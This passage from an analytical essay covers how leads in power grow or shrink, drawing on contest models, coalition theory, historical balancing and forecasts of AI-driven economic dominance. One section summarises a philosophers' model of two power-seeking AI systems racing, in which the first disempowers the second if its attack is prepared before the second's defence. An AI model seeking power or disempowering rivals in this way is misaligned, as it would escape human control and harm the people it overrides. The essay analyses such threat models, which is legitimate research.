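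Costs give large cryptocurrency miners an advantage out of proportion to their size. They can buy machines and electricity more cheaply, and specialised chips long ago displaced ordinary computers. Suppose a small miner takes in $100 a day and spends $95. A miner ten times as large takes in $1,000, but if its costs per machine are 10% lower, it spends $855. Its profit is $145, which is 29 times the small miner's $5, from ten times the computing power. If competition then cuts everyone's revenue by 10%, the small miner loses $5 a day and the large one still makes $45.

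Luck also leads small miners to combine. A miner with 0.001% of the total computing power would win a block about once every two years, so most small miners join a pool, which shares out the rewards and gives them a steady income. In late 2024 three pools, AntPool, ViaBTC and F2Pool, together had more than half of the computing power.

A pool's share overstates what its operator owns, because many of the machines belong to members who can leave. In June 2014 the pool GHash.io briefly passed half of the total computing power, and many miners moved elsewhere. They were concerned that a majority lets its holder block other people's transactions and reverse recent payments, although the holder can't spend other people's coins without their keys. Here a small increase in market share, from 49% to 51%, does give the holder a new power over everyone else.

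## Testing whether a lead grows or shrinks over time

A lead grows over time if reinvested winnings add to it faster than copying by rivals reduces it.

### When winnings pay for the next contest

The ratio form is enough to work out a simple case. This one is an invented illustration, not a model from the literature. Two actors divide a prize in each round according to their capabilities, then spend everything they receive on capability for the next round. If S is the leader's share, then

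new S / (1 − new S) = (old S / (1 − old S))^m

The ratio of the two shares is the leader's odds, so each round multiplies the logarithm of the odds by m. The table starts with the leader's share at 55%.

| Rounds | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 55% | 59.9% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 55% | 69.1% |
| 3 | 50.6% | 55% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 50.3% | 55% | 96.1% |
| 5 | 50.2% | 55% | 99.8% |

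A lead shrinks toward zero when m is below 1, and grows until the leader has almost everything when m is above 1. At m = 2, a leader with 110 units against 100 starts with a 52.4% share, gets 55% in the first round, and passes 99% by the sixth. Someone who saw only the first round would probably call the contest fairly even.

The result depends on treating the outcome of each round as a share of the prize. If the winner took the whole prize instead, the first round would decide the contest, and at m = 2 the actor that starts with 55% would have a 60% chance of winning that round.

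Income from outside the contest protects the weaker side. Suppose m is 2, 40% of the two sides' capability comes from the contest, and they split the other 60% equally. Small leads then shrink by about a fifth each round. If 60% comes from the contest instead, small leads grow, but the leader's share of the prize levels off at 87%.

Under the difference form, the threshold depends on how large the two sides are. Near parity, k times each side's capability has the same effect as m in the ratio form. With k = 0.008 and 100 units each, that product is 0.8 and the balance is stable. If both sides double to 200 units, it becomes 1.6 and the balance is unstable, although the two sides are still equal.

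### Adding copying

Now suppose that after each round the rival copies enough to close a fraction d of the gap, measured in logarithms. Each round then multiplies the log of the odds by m(1 − d), so the balance is stable only if

m(1 − d) < 1

At m = 2, the balance is stable only if the rival closes more than half of the gap in every round by copying. The share must exceed 80% at m = 5 and 95% at m = 20. Below m = 1, the balance is stable without any copying.

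Copying takes time, so whether a lead grows depends partly on the length of a round. Suppose m = 2 and rivals close 60% of the gap each year. If a round takes a year, each round multiplies the gap by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so a 10% lead shrinks. If the leader can reinvest every three months, copying closes only about 20% of the gap per round, and each round multiplies the gap by 1.59. After a year, the 10% lead has grown to 84%. Rivals copy at the same annual rate in both cases, but the leader gets four rounds of compounding a year instead of one.

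To tell which side of the threshold a real rivalry is on, we need not only an estimate of m from battles but also how much of each side's capability comes from its victories and how long it takes to turn a victory into new capability. Hwang's figure of 3.42 for combat power is well above 1, but winning a battle rarely brings a proportional increase in the winner's army the following year.

### What allows anarchy to last

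*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) asks when anarchy can last. Hirshleifer used the word for a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. His examples include struggles between states, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and animals that defend territories. He argued that such a system is fragile, though not chaotic. It lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above what participants need to survive. Otherwise it may give way to a hierarchy or to a formless state he called "amorphy".

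A small extension of the repeated contest shows how both conditions can arise. Suppose two rivals hold shares S₁ and S₂ of some land, and they devote fractions f₁ and f₂ of what they hold to fighting. Their fighting efforts are then f₁S₁ and f₂S₂, and the ratio form redivides the land accordingly. The division stops changing when

S₁/S₂ = (f₁/f₂)^(m/(1 − m))

If the first side devotes a 10% larger fraction to fighting, it ends up with 1.1 times as much land as the other at m = 0.5, 1.5 times as much at m = 0.8, and 2.4 times as much at m = 0.9. The exponent grows without limit as m approaches 1. When m is above 1, a side that gets far enough ahead eventually takes all the land.

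The condition on incomes can fail first. If each side puts into fighting the fraction that leaves it the most for production in the long run, two equal rivals both choose m/(2 − m), which is a third at m = 0.5, two thirds at m = 0.8 and 82% at m = 0.9. A side with 100 units of land has 67, 33 or 18 left to live on. If it needs 25 to survive, the system breaks down once m passes about 0.86, even though neither side is taking over the other.

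These thresholds are far below the one in Hirshleifer's paradox of power, where fighting didn't widen a 10% gap in resources until m passed about 22. That model ends after one round, whereas here each side uses what it wins to fight the next round, so much smaller values of m are enough to destroy the balance.

### Growth that keeps accelerating

A lead can also grow without any fighting, as Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes, so the American economy would stay eight times as large as the British one.

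Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do humans' mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output, so growth would keep speeding up. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

His equation for such growth is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − c·Y₀·t)

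where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and c is a constant. It means that an economy's growth rate is c times its current size, so the larger economy always grows faster. The table uses invented economies of 60 and 40 and a c of 0.0005, which makes the first grow at 3% a year to begin with and the second at 2%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
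| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Shortly after year 33, the equation gives the larger economy an infinite output. That is impossible, so growth must slow at some point, and the argument holds only if growth becomes very fast before then. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of it. He thinks output could double in weeks with the best possible technology.

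Once the leader reaches the limits of technology, the others can catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it is still ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the solar system's resources, its temporary lead would become permanent.

### Trade, supply chains and copying

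The first objection Davidson considers is trade. Countries that trade extensively grow as one economy, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States has about 25% of world output, and if the countries producing the other 75% traded freely with one another, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson finds it plausible that one could reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

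A second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips takes many steps in different countries and requires machines from the Dutch company ASML that would be very hard to replace. Davidson replies that if a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The country could also end trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get terms that preserve its lead.

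He adds that the loss might be brief, because growth would already be very fast. His equation supports this only if growth is in fact that fast, and a leader that cut itself off too early would need decades to recover. After falling to a third of its size, an economy that had been growing at 3% a year would take 67 years to recover, while one that had been growing at 70% would take about three.

Davidson takes copying more seriously than the other objections. Followers can imitate discoveries that the leader had to make itself, which helped Japan and later China grow much faster than the United States for long periods. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar models easier to build, although the company didn't publish its methods. Other developers can train on the answers of any model that is for sale, and engineers can take apart any robot they can buy.

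To stop this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies want to make. The sales would probably be very large because most of the world's factories and workers are outside whichever country leads. An American AI company could earn a lot by showing a German manufacturer how to build better robots, but the robots and much of the knowledge of how to make them would then be in Germany.

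The last objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that members might take the risk anyway, share an ideology that holds them together, or find a way to make binding promises. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. He finds the arguments from ideology and government power the most convincing.

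He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He isn't sure that any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is a group of allies extending the current restrictions on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try. He doesn't consider the possibility that other countries would go to war to prevent it.

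A single company trying to outgrow the rest of the world would be limited by how fast it could build machinery. If it acquired $1 trillion of machinery and had nine months before its rivals caught up in AI, that machinery would have to double every month to exceed the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Davidson first thought this unlikely, but later found it more plausible because the company might by then have AI well beyond human level.

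### Whether a lead in time survives a speed-up

A one-year lead is worth more when progress is faster, provided it remains a one-year lead. Starting from this idea, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted in 2019 Paul Christiano's expectation that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, a scenario known as a soft takeoff. He then argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. With progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be worth as much as those 30 years. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in this way at 30% or more.

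Kokotajlo argued that one project could get ahead of every rival without inventing more than everyone else combined. Many people had dismissed the idea because they assumed it would have to. A project that keeps its own discoveries secret can still use everything that others publish, so it can know more than any rival while producing only a small part of the world's research. If research became 10 to 100 times faster, he didn't expect leaks to speed up as much, because they would still depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four years longer to build its own bomb.

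Christiano replied that a secretive project would cut itself off from trade, while other companies would sell useful technology to one another and use the proceeds to buy computing power, energy and data. Kokotajlo granted part of this. If the economy doubles every year, a project with a fixed budget will see its share of the economy fall to an eighth of its original size after three years. He suggested that a government could solve the problem by taxing the growing economy to pay for a secret project.

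A few months later he found a more basic mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that one of his key arguments had an important flaw and recommended leaving the essay out of a collection of the year's best posts. He still believed a soft takeoff could end in a decisive strategic advantage, but he now thought a strong automatic force works against it, to the extent that many projects share in the speed-up.

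The value of an early lead depends heavily on whether research tools spread between projects. Suppose two projects progress at the same rate and one is a year ahead. If better tools make both ten times as fast on the same day, the leader is still ahead by a year's worth of progress at the original rate, but the rival can now cover that distance in about five weeks, so the lead in time has shrunk by nine tenths. If each project instead has to build the tools itself, the leader speeds up a year before its rival and is ten years' worth of progress ahead, at the original rate, by the time the rival speeds up.

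The same condition applies to copying. Engineers without advanced AI might need months to take a new machine apart and learn to build it, however quickly the leader designed it, and the machine could be obsolete by then. Engineers with AI almost as good as the leader's should be able to copy much faster. So whether someone argues that copying will keep pace usually depends on whether they assume the followers have good AI of their own.

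### Simulations of a lead in AI

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) combines reinvestment and copying in a model of two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. The model tracks the leader's advantage in AI quality, in how widely it uses AI, and in hardware such as chips and data centres. Each advantage can grow or shrink by itself and can also add to the others. In the model, AI can replace human workers completely.

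There are three ways for the lead to keep growing:

- Better AI speeds up research on AI, so a lead in technology feeds itself. This is the scenario that people call an intelligence explosion.
- Wide use of AI produces experience that improves it, and better AI leads to wider use. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.
- The richer bloc spends more on hardware, which allows it to use more AI, learn from that use and become richer still.

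The second mechanism can operate even if each lead would shrink by itself. Suppose the leads in technology and in use would each shrink by 20% a year on their own, but each also adds 30% of its own size to the other every year. Two equal leads then grow by about 10% a year. If each added only 10%, they would shrink by about 10% a year. In general, the leads grow if the product of the two cross-effects (here 0.3 × 0.3) exceeds the product of the two rates of shrinking (0.2 × 0.2).

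The third mechanism matters when hardware limits how much AI each bloc can use. A chip shortage can keep the follower from getting chips if the leader has more money to spend on them, though it might also hold the leader back. Suppose the technology and hardware leads would each shrink by 20% a year on their own, and the hardware lead adds 90% of its own size to the technology lead each year. The overall lead then grows if the leader's income advantage adds more than about 3.6% of its own size to the hardware lead each year.

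Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 sets of randomly chosen values. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. Depending on the head start and the speed of investment, between 39% and 62% of the runs reached a hundredfold gap in income within 20 years. In about a fifth of the runs, the lead tended to disappear. In the rest it was growing, but often so slowly that the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years.

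A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely but hardly changed how often the lead tended to disappear. In this model, the feedbacks determine whether a lead grows, and the length of the head start mostly affects how soon the lead becomes extreme.

The range of 39% to 62% depends on how often the runs assumed that a technology lead feeds itself, so it isn't an estimate of how likely such dominance is. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a technology lead that fed itself. Another 80 reached it mainly by reinvesting in hardware, and two through the development flywheel. Sytsma drew the rate at which a technology lead changes by itself evenly from −0.30 to 0.50 a year, so about 62% of the runs assumed that it would grow. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who accepts the other assumptions but thinks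 there is a 20% chance that a technology lead feeds itself should expect a hundredfold gap about 20% of the time.

The upper limit of 0.50 is partly a guess. For example, it assumes that the leader would keep a quarter of its gain in software research speed despite copying by others. Sytsma had no data on the strength of the links between the use of AI and its quality, and let them vary from zero to very strong.

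He also tested two policies the follower could adopt when the leader became five times as rich. The table shows how often each prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have occurred. Denial restricts the leader's chips, research and data-centre construction. Containment tries to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI.

| Policy | Technology lead feeds itself | Other mechanisms |
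|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

The last column is based on only about 80 runs. A shorter article by Sytsma, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about ten years when technological growth is self-reinforcing and 14.5 years when it isn't. The slower cases are also the easier ones to stop, so there is more time to stop them.

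Sytsma generally advises that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this best for an intelligence explosion, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if it began early and much less often if it began late. With the other mechanisms, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and the policy's strength mattered a lot.

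The model has only two blocs, so no third country can sell chips to the follower, join an alliance or change sides. It measures income but not whether a richer bloc could coerce a poorer one. It also assumes that catching up gets no easier as the gap widens. If followers with more to copy caught up faster, as Sytsma notes, a lead that grows without limit in the model would instead settle at a very large but finite size.

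### Attack time, defence time and lag

Even if a lead is going to disappear, the leader may be able to use it first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, model this as a race between two AI systems that both seek power. The first can start preparing an attack as soon as it is capable enough. The second reaches the same stage later and immediately starts preparing a defence. The first wins if

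attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the first system needs 30 days to prepare an attack, and the second needs 10 days to prepare a defence. If the second system is 10 days behind, its defence is ready on day 20 and both systems survive. If it is 25 days behind, its defence would not be ready until day 35, so the first system wins. How long the systems took to become capable doesn't matter, because it delays both equally.

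It follows that the first system always wins if an attack takes less time than a defence or less time than the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects the lag to last months and both attack and defence to take days. That person might assign probabilities to the possible orderings of the three times and conclude that the first system has at least a 92% chance of ending up alone. The 92% figure illustrates the method and isn't their forecast.

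When the times are uncertain but close together, the result can be much less one-sided. Suppose the lag, attack time and defence time are independent and normally distributed, with averages of 15, 30 and 10 days and a standard deviation of three days each. The first system then wins about 17% of the time.

A general speed-up doesn't change who wins if it shortens the lag, the attack time and the defence time by the same factor. If it shortens only the attack and defence times, it favours the leader. In the example with a lag of ten days, making attack and defence four times as fast cuts them to 7.5 and 2.5 days, so the attack comes five days before the defence is ready. Researchers can estimate lags between AI developers by comparing their models, but attack and defence times are mostly guesswork.

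The model may make dominance look easier than it is. Its attacks by definition permanently disempower any opponent without a finished defence, so an attacker with enough time can always win. Luck plays no part, there is only one round, and the two sides can't bargain. The defender also starts with no defence, whereas a state with hidden nuclear missiles has completed much of its defence before the race begins. To dominate such a state, a leader would need a way to neutralise the missiles as well as a head start.

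## Adding more actors: coalitions and the size of the crowd

The usual answer to the fear that one actor will dominate is that the others will combine against it. When the lead is small, they have the better odds. With the ratio form and Hwang's m of 3.42, a leader with 110 units has a 58% chance of beating one rival with 100, but only an 11% chance of beating two who fight together. Each of the 99 rivals therefore needs only one reliable ally, provided the two arrive together and the leader can't beat them one at a time. It is harder to say whether the ally will come, because helping uses up resources and those who stay out may enjoy the same protection.

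### A game with three rivals

Suppose a leader with 150 units wants to seize a strait that three rivals, with 100 units each, all use. The strait is worth 100 to the leader, and an attempt to take it costs 40. Each rival loses 60 if the leader succeeds, and can send its whole force to guard the strait at a cost of 10.

| Rivals on guard | Leader's chance of success | Leader's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
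| 0 | 100% | 60 |
| 1 | 80% | 40 |
| 2 | 27% | −13 |
| 3 | 9% | −31 |

Two guards are enough to deter the leader. If one rival is already on guard, a second gives up 10 by joining it and avoids an expected loss of 48. The last rival then gains nothing by joining, so it leaves the guarding to the others, which economists call free riding.

That is unfair but doesn't weaken the defence. But if sending a force costs 50 instead of 10, a rival would lose by joining even when its force would decide the outcome. No rival sends one, and the leader takes the strait, even though two forces would have cost 100 in total and saved the three rivals a combined 180.

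Free riding gets worse as the number of actors rises. With the same 300 units split among 30 rivals, it takes 17 of them to deter the leader. Each rival loses 6 if the leader succeeds and 1 if it sends its force, so sending it is worthwhile only if exactly 16 others send theirs. If 17 promise to come and each is 95% reliable, they all arrive only 42% of the time, compared with 90% when only two are needed.

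Allies can prevent free riding when they can withhold protection. If the leader wants to conquer one of its three rivals instead of the strait, two rivals can promise to defend only each other. The third then becomes the easiest target and has a strong reason to join. This doesn't work for the strait, because guarding it protects everyone who uses it.

The leader can also try to buy off a guard. With the original cost of 10, staying is worth 38 to each of two guards and getting rid of one is worth 40 to the leader, so a payment of 39 would suit both sides. But the rival who had been free riding at home would then have reason to take the empty place, and the leader can't afford to pay both.

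Bribery can be much cheaper when each rival expects the others to accept. A rival that expects the other two to stay at home gains only 2 by guarding the strait alone, so it accepts a bribe of 3. The leader then gets the strait unopposed by paying the three rivals a total of 9.

### Coalitions that can turn on their own members

In *The Balance of Power* (1989), the political scientists Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose studied a world in which any coalition with more than half of all resources can take the rest. Suppose three states have 120, 100 and 80 units, and the first two plan to divide up the third. The third can save itself by giving 30 units to the first, which then has 150, exactly half the total. The first state can't hope to get more by attacking with the second, because the second would be the next victim if it let the first pass 150. The resulting split of 150,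 100 and 50 is stable but far from equal.

In their model, a weak state survives only if some coalition needs it to win. If four states have resources of 100, 90, 80 and 10, any two of the larger three have a majority without the smallest, and none of them can reach a majority with only the smallest as a partner, so no other state has a reason to protect it.

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, added the danger that a winning coalition will turn on its own members. In its model, a group with more than half of the power can eliminate the others, and nobody can make a binding promise to stop there. Three actors with 3, 4 and 5 units of power can trust one another, because if any two eliminated the third, the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. If an actor with 10 units joins them, the three have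 12 units between them and eliminate it. Siding with the strongest actor would be a mistake for any of the three, because it would have more than half of the power in a coalition with one or two of them and could then eliminate them.

With 100 equal actors, this reasoning leads to a ruling group of 63. A group of 51 wouldn't last, because 31 of its members could expel the other 20 and then stay together. This is the same danger as in Davidson's example of a bloc that splits again. A group of 63 is safe because 31 members would be just short of half. If one actor has 110 units of power and the rest have 100 each, the model leaves out the stronger one, because it selects the stable winning coalition with the least total power.

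So a small lead can be a disadvantage when coalitions form freely. But both models assume that the stronger coalition always wins and that it loses nothing by fighting. They also leave out the trouble that real coalitions have coordinating.

### Power that has to be kept up

In *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, Papazyan (2025) models many actors who compete repeatedly without forming coalitions. Power in the model is an asset, like an army or a network of political contacts. It takes investment to build, decays at a fixed rate, and can't exceed a ceiling. Costs are convex, so building faster costs more per unit added. In each period the actors compete for a prize worth 1, and their chances of winning follow the difference form.

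Each actor compares the cost of a little more power with the value of the extra chance of winning. In the difference form that value is

k × p × (1 − p)

where p is the actor's current chance of winning. It is greatest when p is one half. An actor that is almost certain to win has little to gain from more power, and so does one that is almost certain to lose.

In a group of N equal actors, p is 1/N. They all stay at the ceiling only if

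k(N − 1)/N² > c

where c is the marginal cost of upkeep, the amount an actor would save by letting its power slip slightly. The table uses the values from one of Papazyan's simulations, in which k is 4, c is 0.30 and the ceiling is 1.

| Equal actors at the ceiling | Each one's chance of winning | Value of a further unit of power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.3% | 0.306 |
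| 13 | 7.7% | 0.284 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.04 |

Equality at full strength is stable with 12 actors but not with 13. In the larger group, each actor faces so many equally strong opponents that its own power is no longer worth maintaining.

Concentrated power, by contrast, is stable. If two of the 13 actors are at the ceiling and the rest have nothing, each of the two wins about 45% of the time, and a further unit is worth 0.99 to it, more than three times the cost of upkeep. A first unit would be worth only 0.03 to a powerless actor and would cost 0.75. A single dictator is also stable. With two actors in total, the dictator holds only about 60% of the maximum because it faces so little threat. With six or more, it holds the maximum because each powerless actor has a small chance of winning and those chances add up.

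Papazyan connects this to the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 argument that large organisations always end up being run by a few people, and concludes that today's concentration of power won't correct itself.

### The corridor between two sides

Papazyan's model extends earlier work by Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, in which a state and its society compete for power. If the two are about equally strong, each has to keep building power to avoid falling behind, so both become strong and neither dominates. If one is far ahead, the discouragement effect leads the other to give up. Acemoglu and Robinson use the term "narrow corridor" for the range of starting points that lead to balance.

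In their version, a dictator always ends up with less power than it would have had under balanced competition, because nobody pushes it. Papazyan finds that this isn't always true with more actors, since a large powerless crowd can push a dictator to the maximum. The corridor also narrows as the number of actors grows, and eventually disappears.

A more decisive contest allows larger groups of equals to remain stable. Doubling k from 4 to 8 raises the largest stable group from 12 to 25, because an actor that falls slightly behind loses more. But it also makes a leader who is already well ahead pull away faster, so it stabilizes only groups that start nearly equal.

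### How far Papazyan's result reaches

The result is narrower than the conclusion about today's societies suggests, because only equality among strong actors becomes unstable. Equality among weak actors can survive, and with the simulation's costs it is stable for any group of four or more. Suppose one of 100 actors is at the ceiling and the rest are about 10% below it. The leader wins only 1.4% of the time, so its next unit of power is worth 0.06, far less than the cost of upkeep. All 100 actors, including the leader, then let their power fall to zero. If the leader instead starts with twice as much power as each of the others, it becomes a dictator.

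The fixed prize matters even more, because each actor's available share shrinks as the group grows. Papazyan shows that equality can survive in large groups if the prize grows fast enough. Growth in proportion to the number of actors is enough, because a further unit of power then keeps its value as the group grows. If 100 actors compete for a prize 50 times as large as the one for two actors, equality at the ceiling is stable again, while dictatorship with a ceiling of 1 is unstable because the powerless now have reason to arm. Papazyan accepts that output tends to grow roughly in line with population, so the fixed prize suits a contest for a single office better than one for a country's whole income.

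In the simulation, with the prize fixed, even a dictatorship becomes unstable beyond 614 actors, so Papazyan's claim that dictatorships survive in groups of any size depends on removing the ceiling. The formula for the largest stable oligarchy appears to contain an algebra error. With these numbers it allows 26 equal oligarchs, but the model's own stability condition allows only 12.

The actors in the model don't look ahead either. Papazyan finds that if they were patient enough, the only stable outcome would be equality at the ceiling, because the benefits of power would far outlast the effort of building it.

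The paper leaves coalitions for later work. An actor can represent a group, such as a party or an ethnic minority, but the model doesn't cover how that group formed or whether it will hold together. It therefore can't show that 99 weaker actors would fail to unite. If 13 actors merged into two equal blocs that stayed united, the two-actor result would apply and the balance would be stable.

### Strong outsiders

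Even without a coalition, an outsider may support the weaker side. *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2013) models two societies that fight over units of land. As long as both hold some land, each is as likely to gain a unit as to lose one. But a society that holds all the land is so much stronger than its landless opponent that it rarely loses any. Hegemonies eventually break down, but the system spends most of its time under one.

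Outsiders who are safe behind mountains or water change this. The model adds their strength to both sides, which helps the weaker side proportionally more. Suppose there are ten units of land, each worth one unit of strength. A society rarely loses land once it is more than ten times as strong as its opponent, and each further point on that ratio makes a loss ten times rarer. If the outsiders have a strength of 0.8, one society or the other controls all the land 99.9% of the time. This falls to 69% at a strength of 1.0 and to 18% at 1.2, where every division of the land is equally common.

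Levine and Modica compare this with the historical record. By their count, one state dominated China for 72% of the 2,234 years after 221 BC, Egypt for 87% of 1,617 years, and Persia for 84% of 1,201 years. India and post-Roman Europe were mostly divided. They attribute the difference to the relative size of outside populations. Central Asia had about 5% of India's population, and Scandinavia and England had about 5% and 8% of continental Europe's, while Mongolia had less than 0.5% of China's.

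The percentages are probably too high, because each period starts when a great state was founded or the country was united. The Chinese count begins at unification and leaves out the preceding centuries of rivalry that Hui studied. Adding the years from 656 BC would reduce China's figure to about 60%. Population is also a poor measure of an outsider's strength, since the Mongols conquered all of China despite their small numbers. And the model's outsiders never take the land for themselves, although the Mongols did.

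### When help prolongs a war

Outside help can preserve a balance of power but do terrible harm. In *Intervention and Peace* (Levine and Modica, 2017), outsiders support whichever side has lost more than a certain amount of land. The effect depends on how early they step in.

If outsiders wait until a side is nearly beaten, their help may be too little to save it. If they step in somewhat earlier, they can keep the weaker side alive without making it strong enough to recover. The two sides then skirmish along a border that hardly moves, which Levine and Modica call a hot peace. If outsiders step in earlier still, the rescued side can counterattack, and it advances until outsiders rescue its opponent. The front then swings back and forth, as it did in Vietnam. If outsiders respond to almost any loss by either side, the fighting shrinks to a narrow strip again. Levine and Modica's example is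 American support for both Egypt and Israel after the Camp David accords of 1978.

By their figures, the Syrian civil war, which they class as a prolonged war, killed about 380 people per 100,000 a year. Sri Lanka's civil war, which they class as a hot peace, killed about 20 per 100,000 a year, but it lasted 26 years, so the total was about 520 per 100,000. The fighting that followed the partition of India and Pakistan killed about 250 per 100,000 and was over in a year. So a coalition that can save a weak state but not end the war may lead to more deaths than a quick defeat would, though defeat does other harm that a death rate doesn't measure.

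### Who starts the fighting

The models so far are about who wins. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Marcos-Prieto (2024) argue in *Conflict initiation function shapes the evolution of persistent outcomes in group conflict* that who attacks matters more in the long run. Their *conflict initiation function* gives the probability that one group attacks another, based on what each has.

In their model, attacks are rare and involve one pair of groups at a time. A group that already owns everything never attacks, because it has nothing to gain. They prove three results for the limit in which attacks become extremely rare:

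- If stronger groups are more likely to attack, the system is almost always in hegemony.
- If weaker groups are more likely to attack, it is almost always in balance.
- If strength makes no difference to who attacks, every distribution of power can persist.

The contest success function affects at most how quickly the system reaches its long-run outcome, even when it favours the weaker side. This is because a distribution of power lasts if few attacks disturb it. When weak groups are the aggressive ones, a hegemony provokes attacks, while an equal division has no weak groups to start them.

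All of this assumes that any attacker, even one with no capability, has some chance of winning something. Bilancini and colleagues defend the assumption with the example of a conquered people that revolts and recovers some land. They acknowledge that the exact ratio form violates it, because that form gives a side with no capability no chance of winning, and a hegemony would then last forever.

Even a positive chance may not be enough if it is very small. Suppose two groups share two units of land. When a group gets an opportunity to attack, it attacks 1% of the time if it has no land and 0.01% of the time if the two groups have equal land. If equal groups fight, land changes hands 80% of the time. The weaker side is more aggressive, so according to the theorem the land should almost always be equally divided.

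| Chance that a landless group's attack succeeds | Share of time in balance |
|---|---|
| 40% | 96% |
| 1% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 0 | 0% |

The theorem holds the chance of success fixed as attacks become rarer, so eventually even a 0.1% chance is large enough. But if attacks are rare and successful revolts are even rarer, the outcome does depend on the contest success function.

It also influences who attacks. A group that expects to win has more reason to start a war, and Bilancini and colleagues accept that strong groups may be more aggressive when the contest favours them. They add that a weak group might attack anyway, for reasons such as terrain suited to guerrillas, a charismatic leader or a code of honour. Their result is a good reason to estimate aggression separately from the chance of winning, but not to ignore the chance of winning.

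### How often coalitions stopped a hegemon

Political scientists developed the theory of balancing mainly from modern European history. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) covers eight cases from other places and periods, which together span more than 2,000 years. The cases listed in the companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), include the Assyrian empire and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

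The researchers counted a state as balancing only if it tried to check the state that might come to dominate the whole system, whether by forming alliances, arming, or copying that state's methods. They counted helping that leading state against a local rival as bandwagoning. They defined hegemony as one state's effective control over other states' foreign policy across most of the system, so Rome qualifies even though it never controlled the Parthian Empire or many of the German tribes.

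Kaufman and colleagues report that the outcome was hegemony "over and over again". They also looked for attempts at balancing that failed, because the theory could be right about how states behave even if it was wrong about the result. Several of the obstacles they describe also appear in the game of the strait. States left resistance to those closer to the danger. A rising power could bribe some opponents or set them against one another, and could do the same to factions within a state. Rulers who wanted to copy a successful rival's army or tax system had to overcome powerful subjects who stood to lose from the reform.

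Another obstacle is that states may not know whom to balance against. An outsider strong enough to restore the balance may also be strong enough to dominate them. Around 200 BC, several Greek states asked Rome for help against Macedon. Rome defeated Macedon and within a few decades dominated Greece itself.

Rising powers did meet some effective resistance. As an empire expanded, it reached peoples who had been outside the system, and some of them formed states to oppose it. Empires also stopped growing when they couldn't govern what they had conquered.

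Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni disputed Kaufman and colleagues' conclusion in *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (2009). Defenders of the theory could argue that it applies only to land powers that border one another, but Kaufman and colleagues answer that most of their cases were of that kind most of the time. Their evidence is enough to reject the claim that balance is the normal state of every international system. It gives a much weaker estimate of how often balancing fails, because they studied only eight cases and didn't choose them at random.

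The answer also depends on whether one judges balancing by how it ended or by how many years it worked. In the period Hui studied, China was divided for more than four centuries before one state conquered the rest. Balancing failed in the end but worked most of the time, and a state that wants to survive the next 50 years may care more about how long balancing lasts.

In ancient farming societies, wealth and power came mostly from land, so a conqueror who could govern new territory became stronger with each victory. Scholars disagree about whether conquest still strengthens the conqueror in modern economies. If it doesn't, a coalition today has more time to form than the neighbours of Rome or Assyria had.

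## Applying the method to widely shared AI

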